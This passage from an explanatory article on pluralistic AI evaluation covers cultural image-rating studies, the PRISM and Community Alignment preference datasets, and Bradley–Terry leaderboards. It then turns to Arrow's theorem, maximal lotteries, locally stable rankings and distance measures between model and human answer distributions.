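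The overall score correlated more strongly with the score for matching the prompt (rank correlation 0.68) than with the score for image quality (0.45). The researchers infer that raters put matching the prompt ahead of image quality, and contrast this with the side-by-side votes in Pick-a-Pic, where image quality often dominates. But the last question on their form asked how well the image reflected the prompt, so a strong correlation with prompt matching was likely. If the form had asked which picture people would rather have, image quality might have counted for more.

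#### Why raters disagreed

Agreement between raters was low, with an alpha of 0.32 for matching the prompt, 0.28 for image quality and 0.36 for the overall score. Their written reasons help explain this. Two raters in Poland both complained that the food in a picture wasn't proper pierogi, but one gave it 0 and the other 0.5. For a Good Friday meal in Brazil, one rater objected that the fish looked raw, while another said that the family didn't look Brazilian. The scores alone don't show whether raters noticed different faults or disagreed about how serious the same fault was.

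Age may also have affected the ratings. Raters aged 45 and over gave an average of 0.68 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.75 from those aged 18 to 24. Random splits of the raters differed by only about 0.01.

#### How automatic scores compared

Automatic metrics agreed poorly with the raters. UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on human preferences and scores, did best at judging how well pictures matched their prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.31. VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o to produce a score and an explanation, reached 0.30. The raters' scores correlated at only 0.38 with one another, so disagreement among raters explains part of the low correlations. Every metric did badly on image quality, and DeQA, a model trained to judge quality, had a correlation of about zero.

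Comparing reasons is a stricter test than comparing scores. Four language models judged how well VIEScore's explanations covered the raters' complaints, and the average rating was 2.19 out of 5. For a picture of a Japanese family at New Year, VIEScore's explanation included praise for the osechi, the traditional holiday dishes, but a rater said that the food looked more like sushi and that the people held their chopsticks strangely. When the team gave VIEScore instructions like those for the human raters, its correlation with the raters' scores rose only from 0.30 to 0.32.

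Nayak and colleagues also used the comments to improve pictures. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country, adding the kinds of detail that raters had found missing. FLUX.1-dev's pictures then scored 8.4 out of 10 on VIEScore, up from 7.3. Because VIEScore misses much of what local people notice, raters would need to confirm the improvement.

### PRISM: what people say they want and what they choose

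In a survey for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries what they cared about. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 text models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, writing their own prompts. Each rating is linked to the rater's survey answers. Raters in CulturalFrames, by contrast, judged prompts that someone else had written, and nobody asked them beforehand what they cared about.

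In the survey, people used a slider to show how important it was that a model be factual, safe, creative and so on. The team then asked each person to choose topics for six conversations, two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four unnamed models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model that scored highest. Afterwards, people rated how well that model had performed on the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality had influenced their choice.

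The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues preferred ratings to votes because ratings show strength of feeling, and because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but can't do the reverse. But ratings are somewhat noisy. Scores bunched at the ends of the slider (1 and 100) and at its starting point (50), and people and cultures may use the same scale differently.

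#### A weak link between the survey and the choices

People's survey answers only weakly predicted the reasons they later gave for their choices. The correlation between a quality's importance in the survey and its reported influence on choices ranged from 0.15 for factuality to 0.30 for safety. The median score for safety fell from 92 out of 100 for importance to 79 for influence, while the median for reflecting the person's values rose from 53 to 72.

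Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations. People may not know what they want until they see it, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. Someone who cares about safety may find that none of the answers is safe, or may talk about recipes, where safety hardly comes up. They may also enjoy provoking a model they wouldn't want to use every day.

The measurements may also explain part of the gap. Nearly everyone said factuality was important (the median was 97), so there was little variation to compare with anything else. The rise for values may partly reflect the instructions, which steered most conversations towards values or controversy. People could also mark a quality as not applicable after a conversation, and did so for values 12% of the time.

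Both sides of this comparison are also self-reports. Someone who says they chose an answer because it was factual may have chosen it for its tone. A stronger test would check whether people who rank creativity highly in the survey give higher ratings to answers that independent judges find creative. Without such a test, a benchmark that relies only on a survey may reward models for qualities that people say they value but rarely choose.

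#### No model suited most people

The ratings also depended heavily on who was talking and about what. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations on controversial topics and worse in open ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. GPT models ranked much lower than on Chatbot Arena, perhaps because PRISM's participants talked more about values and less about coding. Refusing to discuss a topic lowered a model's score, as did phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions."

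In a sample of Americans matched to the census, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three random rivals. In simulations where only men or only white people chose the model, people outside that group tended to get one they liked less. All 21 models date from 2023 or earlier, so their rankings no longer matter, but the results still show how widely people's choices differed.

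After the first exchange in PRISM, both answers came from the same model. They were more alike, and people gave them closer scores.

### Community Alignment: when every answer is alike

If all the answers are similar, no voting format can show how people differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes four secular answers, a religious rater can only choose the best of those, and the vote looks like everyone else's.

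To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. Each prompt came with four answers: two leaning towards opposite sides of a value dimension, one balanced, and one default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Most prompts used the two dimensions behind Saakyan and colleagues' cultural quadrants: traditional versus secular values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. Each person chose answers for 20 prompts.

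People's choices varied widely on both dimensions within every country, while differences between countries were small. Almost all of the 21 language models leaned towards secular values and self-expression when they answered the same prompts in English. Only 41% of people scored in the region that the models covered.

The comparison probably overstates how much more people vary than models do. A model's score is an average over all the relevant prompts, but each person saw only about seven per dimension, so chance alone would spread people's scores more widely. Chance would not explain why all the models leaned the same way.

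#### Asking for different answers at once

Researchers usually collect candidate answers by running a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, four such answers included a traditional one for only 15% of prompts and a survival-oriented one for 30%. More randomness didn't reliably raise these percentages, because it changes the wording of the answers more than the values they express.

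Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They implemented it by asking a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The shares rose to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival-oriented ones, although they hadn't asked for either kind specifically.

They then tested whether the change made preferences easier to learn. Using PRISM's prompts, they had GPT-4o play a rater who always chose the candidate answer closest to one value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned two Llama models on those choices. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value only slightly more often than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won about 70% to 90% of the time.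 GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the test shows that choices among these candidates can reveal which value a rater prefers, but not that real people's choices would reveal it as clearly.

The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters chose one of four answers. For the first message, three came from the new method and one was an ordinary Llama answer. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. The median rater held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which shows more of each person's taste. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, so researchers can check whether someone chose an answer for its values or for another reason, such as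 its length.

### Making candidate pictures differ

Image models have the same problem. When Nayak and colleagues generated four pictures for each CulturalFrames prompt with FLUX.1-dev, each set contained the equivalent of only 1.5 distinct images on average. They used the Vendi score, which estimates variety from how similar the images are. The measure is rough, since Albuquerque and colleagues found that even a well-tuned version matched people's judgements of variety only about 65% of the time. But a manual check also found that, for 20 prompts where raters had identified a cultural mistake, at least three of the four pictures repeated it. For a prompt about visitors removing their shoes before entering a Hindu temple, all four pictures showed people with their shoes on.

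Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, also found surprisingly little variation between images when they repeated prompts with SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell. In the wedding example, a model might produce four versions of picture A. People who would have chosen picture B can then vote only on details such as the light or the flowers, so the benchmark may record that people agree when they don't.

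Adding more models may not solve this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes the sameness of language models' answers to open-ended questions as a serious obstacle to pluralistic alignment. Dai and colleagues asked four image models for a bride and groom, and all four drew a white couple.

One solution is to change how the model generates a set of pictures. Harrington and colleagues adjust the random noise from which each picture starts, so that the finished pictures differ more. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) presents another method, which makes FLUX.1-dev's compositions more varied with little effect on how well they match the prompt. These methods could give raters a wider choice, but a new composition doesn't necessarily express a different value. For example, a new picture might move the table to the garden but still show the father giving the toast.

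Designers could get closer to Community Alignment's method by having a language model write four descriptions of a wedding dinner that differ in who speaks, how people sit and what they eat. An image model would then draw each one. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues' results suggest that this is feasible, since FLUX.2's pictures became much more varied when prompts described the missing scenes.

Before collecting votes, designers could ask a few people to count the different kinds of speaker in each set. Counting worked well for Albuquerque and colleagues, whose raters reached an alpha above 0.8 when comparing sets from five image models, including Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1. But those raters counted simple things such as colours and materials, and they might agree less about social roles.

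Votes on these pictures would show which kind of dinner people want, but not how often a model produces it, because the variety would come from the rewritten prompts. Designers could therefore include in each set one picture made from the original prompt, as Community Alignment did with its ordinary Llama answer, and record how often each group of raters chooses that picture.

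## Combining votes into a ranking

Most large leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model to turn raters' votes into scores. LMArena runs all its leaderboards, for images as well as text, on one open-source package that fits these scores in a few lines of code.

### How Bradley–Terry scores work

Suppose each AI model *i* has a positive strength γ_i. The chance that *i* beats *j* in a vote is its share of their combined strength:

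P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

A model of strength 3 therefore beats a model of strength 2 in 60% of votes. A model's score is the logarithm of its strength, u_i = log γ_i, which turns the formula into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_i − u_j)))

The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 1,000 to every score changes no prediction, so a site can start its scale at any number.

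To find the scores, let w_ij be the number of votes for *i* over *j*, and n_ij the number of times the two met. For any set of scores, the probability of getting exactly the recorded votes is the product of P(i beats j)^w_ij over all pairs, in both directions. Statisticians call this the likelihood, and a program looks for the scores that make it as large as possible. At that point, every model satisfies

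Σ_j w_ij = Σ_j n_ij × P(i beats j)

The left side is the number of votes the model won, and the right side is the number its score predicts. The program can raise the scores of models that won more often than predicted and lower the others until the two sides match. So when every pair of models is compared equally often, ranking models by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

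Real sites don't show every pair of models equally often. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method published for LMArena, which shows pairs more often if they will reduce uncertainty most. To compensate, the method divides each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair.

A model that has won all its votes has no finite score, because raising the score always improves the fit. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for finite scores to exist: for every way of splitting the models into two sets, each set must contain a model that has beaten one from the other set. A new model with few votes can easily violate this condition, so designers may add a small penalty for extreme scores.

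The basic formula also doesn't account for ties. The simplest remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Another, which HUMAINE uses in an extended form, gives ties their own probability, proportional to ν√(γ_i γ_j), where ν reflects how readily people declare ties. If ν is 0.5, two equally strong models tie in one vote out of five, and models with strengths of 4 and 1 tie in one out of six.

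#### The assumption of one shared order

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that fitting a single set of scores treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. This assumption greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The 102 models on Arena's vision board in March 2026 formed 5,151 pairs, but Bradley–Terry describes all of them with 101 differences in score. It can therefore rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with other models.

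The assumption also requires that odds multiply. If A beats C by three votes to two, and C beats B by three to two, then A must beat B by nine to four, or with 69% of the votes. Votes from people with opposed tastes may not follow this pattern.

### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose three text-to-image models draw wedding dinners. Model A draws formal dinners at a long table, B draws guests on the floor around shared dishes, and C draws shared dishes on a long table. Sixty percent of voters prefer formal dinners and rank the models A, C, B. The other 40% prefer informal dinners and rank them B, C, A. Everyone votes according to their ranking, and every pair of models appears equally often.

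A then beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and C beats B by the same margin. Adding up each model's shares gives 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. The fitted scores are about 0.27, 0 and −0.27, so the ranking is A, C, B. A comes first even though 40% of voters rank it last.

These scores predict that A beats B 63% of the time (the true figure is 60%) and that the other two pairs split 57 to 43. These small errors are the only sign that there are two groups. Someone who saw only the scores could equally conclude that everyone slightly prefers A.

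Suppose nobody changes their mind, but the informal group becomes more active and casts 55% of the votes. B beats C, C beats A and B beats A, each by 55 to 45, so the ranking reverses completely to B, C, A. If the informal group is still 40% of the people, its members only need to vote about 1.8 times as often as the others. On an open voting site that doesn't record who its voters are, this shift in activity would look the same as a real change in taste.

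#### What more votes can't fix

Collecting more votes doesn't necessarily show how strongly people feel. Suppose six in ten raters favour A by 2 units on the Bradley–Terry scale and the other four favour B by 4 units. A wins about 54% of votes, though the average preference is 0.4 units in favour of B. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* makes the general point that single comparisons from many people reveal the average chance of winning, which is not the same as the average preference. Asking each rater several times would reveal more, since those who favour B would choose B 98% of the time, while those who favour A would choose A 88% of the time.

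*AnyRank* (2026) gives a related example from robotics. One robot controller scores 0.85 on every trial. A second scores 1 on 70% of trials and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.7. The second controller wins 70% of the comparisons, so Bradley–Terry ranks it higher, and more data only makes the ranking more certain. An image model that alternates between superb and useless pictures could beat a consistent one in the same way. That may be the right result for a user who generates four pictures and keeps the best, but not for one who needs every picture to be usable.

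### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Two groups with opposite tastes at least produce a consistent order, but three equal groups may not. Suppose one group ranks the models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

Each model wins half its votes, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, but every pair actually splits 67 to 33. Fang and colleagues explain that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like this.

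Margins of error don't reveal the problem. Arena lists a "rank spread" for each model, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the models' margins of error allow. Every model in the cycle would have a spread of first to third, even though the voters have firm and conflicting preferences. Three models that voters couldn't tell apart would have the same spread.

In social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, a model that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes is called a Condorcet winner. In the wedding dinner example, the Condorcet winner is A when the formal group casts 60% of votes and B when the informal group casts 55%. In the cycle, no model is a Condorcet winner.

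Cycles occur in real benchmark data, although the best evidence comes from performance measures rather than human voters. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM MMLU, a test of 23 language models on 57 subjects, and treated each measure as a voter. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, because accuracy, speed and brevity favoured different models. The paper found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but it searched many combinations of measures to find them. Speed and accuracy may also conflict more sharply than people's tastes do.

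#### What the theorem rules out

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, so does the group ranking.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank X against Y.
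- No single voter always decides the result.

Bradley–Terry violates the condition that the order of two models depends only on votes between them. In the wedding dinner example, with the formal group at 60% of voters, suppose B's developer enters two slightly worse copies of B. Everyone prefers B to the first copy and the first copy to the second. A now beats each of the other four models by 60 to 40, so its vote shares total 2.4. B still gets only 0.4 against each of A and C, but it wins every vote against its copies, so its total is 2.8. B moves from last place to first, although 60% of voters still prefer A to B.

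Real voters would not prefer B to its copies every time, and B would need more than 80% of the votes against each copy to overtake A. But the effect matters because developers often release several versions of a model. Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals when they averaged each model's ranks. In one subject, adding Llama-2 reversed the order of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5, and such reversals were possible in 44 of the 57 subjects.

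*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that comparing each pair of models by majority vote avoids the problem, because a third model can't change the result between two others. However, the majorities may form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

#### What the theorem allows

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule works for every possible set of rankings, but many sets cause no trouble, so the theorem doesn't imply that every leaderboard is wrong. Suppose everyone agrees on which dinners are more formal. Each person has a favourite level of formality and likes dinners less the further they are from it. Such preferences are "single-peaked", and their majorities can't form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures in HELM MMLU, and in 1,426 of them the rankings were single-peaked in every subject.

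The formal and informal groups also have single-peaked preferences, with C in the middle. Majority voting ranks their options consistently, but the top option is the last choice of 40% of voters. A benchmark's ranking can therefore be free of cycles and still serve a large minority badly.

The theorem also assumes that voters supply only rankings, so it doesn't cover ratings that are comparable between people. It applies only to rules that must produce a ranking, so a rule that selects a set of good models, or gives each model a probability, can avoid its conclusion. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) recommends that designers first decide which properties they want and then choose a voting rule that has them.

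### Maximal lotteries

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, start from a rule that gives each model a probability. They first record the margin of every pair:

M_ij = (w_ij − w_ji) / n_ij

If *i* beats *j* by 60 votes to 40, the margin is 0.2, and M_ji is −0.2. A lottery *p* assigns each model a probability. Imagine that an opponent sees *p* and chooses a lottery *q* to beat it. The expected margin between them is pᵀMq, and a maximal lottery is the *p* that does best against the strongest opponent:

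p* = arg max_p min_q pᵀMq

A maximal lottery never loses on average to any other option or lottery. When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery picks it with probability 1. In the wedding dinner example, it always picks A when the formal group casts 60% of votes, and always picks B when the informal group casts 55%.

In the cycle, every margin is 1/3. Always choosing A would lose to C by 1/3. The maximal lottery gives each model a probability of 1/3, which makes the wins and losses cancel against every opponent. Bradley–Terry also treats the models equally, but it wrongly predicts that each pair splits evenly.

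A developer could use the probabilities to choose a model at random for each request. For a benchmark, the list of models with a probability above zero is more useful, though it is a top tier rather than a ranking. Copies don't distort this list. After B's developer enters two worse versions of B, A still beats every other model and keeps a probability of 1.

The informal group, however, is no better off than under Bradley–Terry. Maximal lotteries use pooled votes, so the majority's favorite model can still get all the probability. A small shift in each group's share of the votes can also change the result abruptly. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, and both to model 3, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which model 3 beats model 1. All the margins are 0.6. Model 1 gets a probability of 1 if English speakers cast 51% of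 votes, but if they cast 49%, models 1 and 3 get about half each, even though English speakers like model 3 least.

#### Protecting groups from a change in the mix

The robust version keeps a separate margin matrix M⁽ᵏ⁾ for each group *k* and doesn't take the groups' shares of the vote as fixed. The designers choose a radius ρ, the largest part of the total weight that might move from some groups to others. The robust lottery is the one that does best under the worst mix within that radius:

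p* = arg max_p min_w min_q pᵀ(Σ_k w_k M⁽ᵏ⁾)q

This is the ordinary maximal lottery when ρ = 0. With ρ = 1, any group might be the whole population, so the lottery has to protect whichever group does worst.

For the wedding dinners, a radius of 0.15 lets the formal group's share range from 45% to 75%, which includes the reversal. The robust lottery then gives A a probability of 5/6 and B 1/6. With ρ = 1, A and B get half each. If the informal group compares a model drawn from this even lottery with its favourite, B, the draw is B half the time, which counts as a tie, and loses the other half. This gives the group a win rate of at least 25%, compared with zero if the rule always chose A. In the three-group cycle, each model keeps a probability of 1/3.

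#### Results on LMArena and HUMAINE votes

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on votes about text models. They used 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models, cast between April and July 2025, and grouped them by the language of the prompt. English accounted for 26,172 votes, followed by Polish, Russian and Chinese.

The ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a version that also tracked cost, the robust lottery spread its probability over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, a larger radius raised the win rate of the worst-served language groups and slightly lowered that of the best-served. It also made the results more stable, as the gap between win rates on the fitting and test votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to about 2.

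The team used 15 models from HUMAINE, grouped voters by ethnicity, and found the same pattern of results. They also tried grouping by political affiliation but report no test by age, which divided HUMAINE's participants most. The HUMAINE results therefore provide little evidence of how much the method would gain where disagreement is greatest.

Evidence for the sharpest disagreements between language groups on LMArena is thin. For each pair of models, the team calculated how often two randomly chosen language groups would favour different models. The five most divided of the 253 pairs had rates of 42% to 47%. But the comparison for the most divided pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, rests on 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. With so few votes, some of these disagreements are probably due to chance.

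Choosing ρ is partly a value judgement. Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for a radius that covers sampling error in the groups' shares. For the LMArena votes, this radius is about 0.025 at 95% confidence. A designer who sets ρ at 1 goes much further and decides that no group should do badly, however small it is.

### Pluralistic leaderboards

The robust lottery needs to know each voter's group. Haghtalab and colleagues want a ranking that also protects groups nobody has labelled.

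In an example from Haghtalab and colleagues, 60% of voters rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry gives the majority's order, so a user who tries the top three models on the leaderboard gets a, b and c, the three that 40% of voters like least. A second population has ten different rankings but splits exactly the same way on every pair of models. The leaderboard is therefore the same, but its top three now include every voter's favourite.

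Rules that use only the pooled results, including the ordinary maximal lottery, cannot distinguish these populations. Distinguishing them requires keeping several votes from the same person linked.

The condition they adopt is local stability. Let W_k be the top *k* models. The ranking is locally stable if, for every *k* and every model *a* outside W_k,

share of users who prefer a to every model in W_k ≤ 1/k

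In the six-model example, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three models. This exceeds the limit of 1/3, so the Bradley–Terry ranking fails. Moving f to third place solves the problem, because every user then has their favourite in the top three.

Local stability is a weaker condition for short lists. In the wedding dinner example, 40% of voters prefer B to both A and C, but the limit for a top two is 50%. The ranking A, C, B is therefore locally stable, even though it puts the informal group's favourite last. Local stability would help that group only if the leaderboard had more models.

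#### Building a stable ranking

The algorithm for choosing a set of *k* models works in rounds:

1. It finds a lottery over small sets of models such that no outside model would attract too many users.
2. From the sets in that lottery, it chooses the one that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user is satisfied if their favourite in the chosen set is at least as good as their favourite in a randomly drawn set at least about a quarter of the time.
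3. It keeps the chosen set, leaves out the satisfied users and repeats the process for the others with a set about half as large.

To make a ranking, the method builds sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and lists them in that order. A simpler variant adds one model at a time but has no comparable proof.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for a single set of k models, the share of users who prefer an outside model to everything in the set is at most about 16/k. For the top k places of a full ranking, the bound is about 64/k. A share can't exceed 100%, so these bounds guarantee nothing for a set of up to 16 models or for the top 64 places of a ranking. Evidence about the top ten, which is the part most people read, has to come from experiments.

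They ran a simulation based on LMArena votes for 20 text models. The simulated users' rankings clustered around the rankings for the 20 largest prompt categories. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry order violated the condition for the top four and top five. With more variation, it violated the condition only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation it never did, because no large group remained to object. Both new methods satisfied the condition at every list length.

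The simulated users represent kinds of prompt more than kinds of people, since one person may ask for both code and poems. In a sample run listed in the appendix, the stable ranking from Haghtalab and colleagues' simpler method put Gemini 2.5 Pro first and an earlier preview of the same model second. The preview qualified for its place under the rule because it led in the two largest categories, but a reader looking for real alternatives would learn little from the top two.

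The main practical obstacle is that these methods need many votes from each person. In sample runs, the method with the proof used 39,080 users (a median of 24 comparisons each), and the simpler one used 74,150 users (a median of five). Voters in the VisionArena data averaged only about two each. The algorithm also picks each new pair based on earlier answers, so it can't run on votes that a site has already collected. Recruited raters, such as those in Community Alignment, are a better fit because they usually make many more comparisons each.

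### Using known groups

If designers know which group each voter belongs to, a simpler option is to publish a separate ranking for each group. For the wedding dinners, these would be A, C, B for one group and B, C, A for the other. Separate rankings show how the groups differ, but each is based on fewer votes, and readers have to decide which group they belong to.

Benchmark designers can also reweight the votes to match a population, as HUMAINE does with census data. If the informal group is 40% of the population but casts 55% of votes, each of its votes counts 40/55, or 0.73, and each formal vote counts 60/45, or 1.33. This restores the ranking A, C, B. Petrova and colleagues report their weighted results as the expected number of points for a model that faces each of the other 27 once, with 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Reweighting corrects for uneven turnout, but a minority group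 still has only its population share of the weight in the score.

Scoring each model by its lowest win rate in any group gives a minority more influence. Model A wins all its votes in the formal group and none in the informal group, so it scores 0%, as does Model B. Model C wins half its votes in each group and comes first with 50%.

| Rule | Formal 60%, informal 40% | Three groups in a cycle | Information needed |
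|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | A, C, B | Three-way tie | Votes |
| Maximal lottery | A for certain | 1/3 each | Votes |
| Robust lottery, ρ = 1 | A and B, 1/2 each | 1/3 each | Votes and groups |
| Local stability | Any order with A in the top two | Any order | Several votes per person |
| Separate rankings | A, C, B and B, C, A | Three rankings | Votes and groups |
| Reweighting | A, C, B, whatever the turnout | Three-way tie | Votes, groups and population shares |
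| Worst-served group | C, then A and B tied | Three-way tie | Votes and groups |

The robust lottery and the worst-group score both protect minorities, but the robust lottery leaves out C while the worst-group score ranks it first. The robust lottery compares its choice with each group's favourite, and C always loses to that favourite. The worst-group score compares each model with an average rival. Which method is better depends on how people will use the models. If everyone has to look at the same picture, such as a poster for a wedding venue, C makes sense as a compromise. If an application can offer each couple a choice of models, it should include A and B.

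Worst-group scores are also the most vulnerable to chance. A win rate based on 50 votes has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 20 such groups, chance alone will often make one look badly served, and adding more groups can lower the score but never raise it.

### The case for a single ranking

Arena's *FAQ* gives three reasons for using a single Bradley–Terry ranking: the method is well proven, it is quick to compute, and designers can easily extend it, for example to adjust for style. It also works with one vote per person and no personal information, which suits an open site. The alternatives need more votes per person and some personal information, or enough votes in every group to estimate each margin directly.

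A single ranking is also much easier to read. Most people who consult a leaderboard want to know which model to try first, and they can see that at a glance in a list. A lottery over four models, or 22 separate rankings, takes more work to interpret. Every extra choice, such as which groups to protect and how strongly, also gives the designers another way to influence the result.

A simple ranking loses little information when voters mostly agree. If one model beats every rival in every group, the ordinary and robust lotteries both give it a probability of 1, so the more complex methods offer no benefit. This is likely when models differ mainly in competence, such as in whether they can draw hands correctly. As models improve and more of their pictures are acceptable, taste should account for more of the votes, and a single ranking will leave out more of the differences in voters' preferences.

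Designers can keep the single ranking and still test whether it hides serious disagreement among voters. They would need to record which groups voters belong to, with their consent, and link each person's votes under an anonymous code. They could then publish each group's margins next to the overall scores, and check whether a large share of voters prefers some lower-ranked model to every model in the top five.

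## Comparing a model with the full range of human answers

All the rules in the previous section turn votes into a ranking or a choice of models. Designers can also preserve the disagreement and measure how closely a model's answers match the whole spread of human answers. They use distances between proportions for distributional pluralism and coverage scores for Overton pluralism. Nearly all the evidence on both comes from text models.

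### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Suppose people rate a picture of a wedding dinner from 1 to 5. Forty per cent give it 1, 10% give it 2, nobody gives it 3, 10% give it 4 and 40% give it 5. An automated judge, an AI model that scores pictures in place of people, always gives it 3. A benchmark that compared averages would show no error, because the average human rating is also 3, even though nobody gave that rating.

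Total variation is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

TV = ½ Σ |human share − model share|

Total variation here is ½ × (0.4 + 0.1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 1, the highest possible value, because the people and the judge have no rating in common. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) points out that total variation gives every mismatch the same penalty, however far apart the options are.

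Wasserstein distance also counts how far apart they are. It is the smallest average number of steps that ratings have to move to turn one set into the other. In this example, 80% of the ratings move two steps to reach 3 and 20% move one step, so the distance is 1.8. For longer scales, it is easier to add up the gaps between cumulative shares:

W = Σ |human share at or below j − model share at or below j|

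Summing over every rating *j* except the last gives 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.8. *ChronoCulture* (2026) divides this sum by the length of the scale, here four steps, so that questions with different scales are comparable. The result is 0.45.

| Judge | Average rating | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Each rating equally often, at random | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

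The two measures rank "always 3" and "always 1" differently. For ratings, Wasserstein distance is usually the better choice because it accounts for a 4 being closer to a 5 than a 1 is. It makes no sense for a question such as who should give the toast, because the distance would depend on the order in which the designers listed the bride, the father and the grandmother. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) therefore uses Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and Jensen–Shannon distance, which like total variation ignores order, for unordered ones.

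Language models sometimes behave like the judge that always says 3. *Who Owns That?* (2026) asked people and models how to divide ownership in 42 scenarios. In one scenario, some people chose nearly equal shares and others gave everything to the purchaser, while the models converged on an unequal division that gave both partners something.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with shoppers in a 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles in Korea. For the quantity people bought, no model came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that used the overall human shares for every experimental condition. Some models that matched the human averages well were further from the distribution than this baseline.

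A model can also score a small distance while leaving out a minority's answer. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% has a total variation of only 0.1, but it never gives the answer that 10% of the group chose. They also show that errors for different groups can cancel out. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer wedding picture A, and a model reverses the two figures. Its overall split is still correct, so total variation is 0 for the population but 0.6 for each group.

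### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would not average a distance of zero from human answers, because benchmarks compare it with a sample of people. Suppose 60% of a population prefers picture A and a model returns A 60% of the time. Ten raters might split seven to three or five to five, and the total variation distance between the model and the raters would average 0.12. With 1,000 raters, it would average about 0.01.

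Researchers estimate this unavoidable error by comparing people with each other. The result is the noise ceiling, the best score a model can reasonably reach (for distances, some call it a noise floor). *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) splits the respondents in each group into random halves and measures the distance between the halves. Correcting for this distance matters most for narrow groups, which have few respondents, because a model would otherwise seem worse at imitating them than it is.

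*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) shows that how closely language models match human answers can depend heavily on how researchers set them up. On a questionnaire about belief in a just world, two halves of the human sample were 0.05 apart in Wasserstein distance. The models were 0.19 away from people on average, with most results between 0.04 and 0.36. That range runs from about the distance between the two human halves to about seven times that distance.

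Sampling error in human survey averages also limits how closely a model can correlate with them. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), sampling error accounts for about a fifth of the variation between societies in these averages, so a model's correlation with them can reach only about 0.90.

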